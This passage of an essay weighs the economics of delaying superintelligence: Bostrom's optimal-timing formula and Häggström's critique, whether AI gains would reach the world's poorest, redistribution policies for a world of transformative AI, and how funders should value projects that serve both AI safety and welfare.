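In August 2025 Houlden added a correction. His code had sometimes settled on an answer that was better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and new code found that a pause was optimal in certain settings. He did not update the old table, so its zeros are not evidence against a pause.

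Houlden acknowledges that time alone doesn't make AI safer. Somebody has to pay for research during the pause, so a larger safety budget makes each month of the pause more useful.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In 2003, Bostrom thought cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. That calculation included everyone who might ever live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who already exist and reaches a very different answer. He compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day.

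He supposes that the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then increases the years people can expect if the chance *p* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *p*) · 1,400 > 40,

which means any *p* below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

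That is a choice between now and never. When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom's formula recommends launching once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. It gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
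|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research progresses slowly, waiting can be pointless, so launching at a 50% risk of killing everyone is sometimes the best choice under the formula. But the last two columns show that, for a starting risk of 50%, if more money for safety research raised the pace from 10% to 50% a year, everyone, including the poor, would get the benefits five years sooner, and the risk at launch would be about 3% instead of 19%.

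The waiting times are probably too short, because the model has too many people dying in the first years. At a constant death rate of 1/40, 200 million of today's eight billion people would die in the first year. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. At that lower rate, the formula implies that a society facing a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, so the best wait is somewhere in between.

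Bostrom's richer versions of the model add discounting, a better quality of life after the launch, and safety tests. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then hold it back for a few months or years. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

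Häggström, a longtime reader of Bostrom's work, was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and what living people want for them. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. The paper also never mentions consent, which he would require from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a gamble.

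Bostrom claims less for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* than Häggström fears. In the forum version, he notes that he left the analysis of existential risk for future work that may never appear. In a reply to a reader, apparently also by Bostrom, concern for existing people is suggested as one possible caucus in a moral parliament. A funder could use the paper to represent that caucus, but she would still need delegates for everyone else.

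### Would the benefits of AI reach the worst-off?

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Many of them may not live to see a later launch. The poor tend to die sooner, and life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest.

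The argument works only if the benefits reach the worst-off, and the paper leaves who gains outside its scope. Children who die of malaria in the DRC usually die because they lack medicines and nets that already exist and cost a few dollars. Better technology won't save these children unless somebody pays to deliver it.

Jones points out that poor people would accept larger gambles for higher living standards, but in his first model this depends on how much of the growth reaches them. With logarithmic utility, a person who lives on $700 a year values a year of her life at about two years of consumption. If AI raised her consumption by 10% a year at an annual risk of 1%, she should accept a total risk of 55%, compared with 33% for the average American. If her consumption grew by only 2% a year, she should accept a total risk of about 2%. If it grew by only 1%, she should want the AI switched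 off, however rich it made other people.

Economic growth elsewhere doesn't entitle the world's poorest people to a share of it. Doubling the income of 700 million people who live on $700 a year would cost $490 billion annually, less than half a percent of current world output. Rich countries could afford that without AI, but they are cutting aid.

If the benefits did reach poor countries, saving lives now would be worth far more than usually estimated. A child saved by a bed net might gain 60 years of ordinary life. If she instead lived to see a launch with an 80% chance of success and Bostrom's 1,400-year life expectancy, she could expect about 1,120 years. Safety research that cut the risk from 20% to 10% would add another 140, so the net and the research would each make the other more valuable.

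### Which policies would share the gains?

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals for an economy in which AI can do all essential work better than people. Wages now spread income fairly widely because each person has one brain to work with, but capital is much more concentrated. The paper cites estimates for the United States on the Gini scale, where 0 means complete equality and 1 means that one person has everything: 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

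In their framework, companies can copy AI software onto any suitable machine, so software becomes plentiful and the machines become scarce. The share of income that goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital therefore rises towards 100%. A policy keeps working only if it is tied to that capital:

| Policy | Who owns the capital | Lasting effect on income inequality |
|---|---|---|
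| Universal basic capital (everyone gets a stake in companies) | more people | large reduction |
| Tax on capital, computing or robots, paid out equally | no change | large reduction |
| Sale of permits to build computers and robots, paid out equally | no change | large reduction |
| Tax on land, energy or consumption, paid out equally | no change | smaller reduction |
| Tax on the use of AI models (a "token tax"), paid out equally | no change | almost none |

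A token tax could work well at first, while AI companies earn large profits from their software, but it would raise less as those profits shrank relative to the rest of the economy.

Giving people stakes in capital can have the same effect on incomes as taxing capital income. Take two people who earn $90,000 and $10,000 from capital. If the government takes half of this income in tax and pays the money out equally, they end up with $70,000 and $30,000. Giving them equal stakes in half of the capital produces the same incomes. Growiec and colleagues prefer stakes because the owners of taxed capital would keep trying to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. However, people must not be able to sell their stakes, or the poorest would probably sell first.

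Universal basic income, an equal cash payment to everyone, is neutral by the paper's main measure, which tracks the gaps between people. The overall effect depends on which tax pays for it. Someone who puts the worst-off first would judge the payment differently, because giving everyone $700 would double the income of a person who has $700, even if every gap stayed the same.

The framework does not estimate the size of these effects, and it assumes that people keep control of AI. A stake in AI companies pays nothing after a catastrophe, so the multiplicative model applies. Safety work raises the stake's expected value, and the stake gives poor people more to gain from safety.

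National versions of these policies would do little for the worst-off globally. The government of the DRC can't tax a data centre in Texas, and an American capital fund would pay Americans. Growiec and colleagues consider countries whose AI and machines belong to foreigners, where domestic inequality may fall, but only because the profits leave. They mention a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales in a country, which would give poor countries something to collect, though not much while their people buy so little. They also think most of the policies would work better with international coordination, because capital moves easily.

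Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund slightly resembles universal basic capital, but nobody outside the company has a right to a payment. A philanthropist who wants the poorest to benefit from AI could fund work on rules that give them such a right. That work would probably be cheap compared with bed nets for a whole country, and far less certain to help anyone.

### Spending that serves both goals

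Pandemic preparedness is the most obvious candidate for spending that helps both goals, because masks and vaccines can protect people from both engineered and natural viruses. Ordinary pandemics can do great harm to the poor. The World Bank estimated that Covid-19 pushed about 70 million people into extreme poverty in 2020.

The welfare gains alone can justify a good deal of spending on pandemic preparedness. The World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. At $5,000 per life, saving as many people through aid would cost about $75 billion, so lowering the chance of another such pandemic by one percentage point is worth about $750 million in aid. This comparison favors preparedness because it counts all lives equally, while Covid mostly killed older people and aid mostly saves small children. Any reduction in existential risk would be an additional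 benefit.

A funder can judge a joint project by comparing a dollar spent on it with the last dollar she spends on each goal. For example, a dollar for masks might do 60% as much for safety as the last dollar spent on safety, and 50% as much for welfare as the last dollar spent on welfare. If she has divided her budget well, those two last dollars are equally valuable to her, so a dollar for masks is worth 60% + 50% = 110% of either, and she should buy them. In general, a joint project is worthwhile if the two percentages add up to more than 100.

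A funder with separate budgets could easily miss a project that serves both goals. If the project is 60% as good per dollar as the safety team's usual grants and 50% as good as the health team's, both teams will turn it down. But if the safety team paid 55% of the cost and the health team 45%, each would get about 10% more for its money than from its usual grants.

The same test rules out weaker projects, such as a health app that helps the worst-off 70% as much as nets and is supposed to improve AI safety 10% as much as a safety grant. Its sponsors could still truthfully say that it serves both goals. A funder who gives either goal strict priority would reject the masks too, because she counts only one of the percentages.

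### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

An AI catastrophe is one of several that a society might try to prevent. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck proved in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society should not necessarily prevent them all, even if preventing each one passes the usual cost-benefit test on its own.

Suppose a society faces five equally bad catastrophes. It would be willing to give up 20% of its consumption forever to avert any one of them, and doing so would cost 15%, so each project is worth funding on its own. But paying for all five would leave people with 0.85⁵, or 44%, of what they consume now, and each further sacrifice would hurt more than the one before.

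Martin and Pindyck's rule is to choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + *B*₁ + *B*₂ + …)/((1 + *K*₁) · (1 + *K*₂) · …).

*B* and *K* are the benefit and cost of each project, converted into units of well-being. The benefits add up, while the costs multiply. If well-being responds to consumption as in Jones's models with γ = 2, then *B* = 1/(1 − 0.20) − 1 = 0.25 and *K* = 1/(1 − 0.15) − 1 ≈ 0.18, with these results:

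| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.063 |
| 2 | 1.084 |
| 3 | 1.075 |
| 4 | 1.044 |
| 5 | 0.998 |

The society should avert two of the five and live with the other three. Averting all of them is slightly worse than doing nothing.

This interaction matters for budgets as large as Jones's baseline, in which safety spending is 15.8% of GDP. A government that spent that much on AI safety would have good reason to spend less on asteroids, pandemics and foreign aid than separate studies of each would recommend. The interaction is very small when the projects are small. Philanthropists' $1.8 billion for AI safety is a tiny fraction of world consumption, so they can evaluate each grant separately with little error.

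Extinction risks also interact in the opposite direction. If the risk from AI is 10% and an unrelated risk is 50%, removing the AI risk raises the chance of surviving both by five percentage points, from 45% to 50%. If the other risk is already gone, the same work raises that chance by ten points, from 90% to 100%. A funder choosing between AI safety and pandemic preparedness may therefore find that success in one is a reason to spend more on the other.
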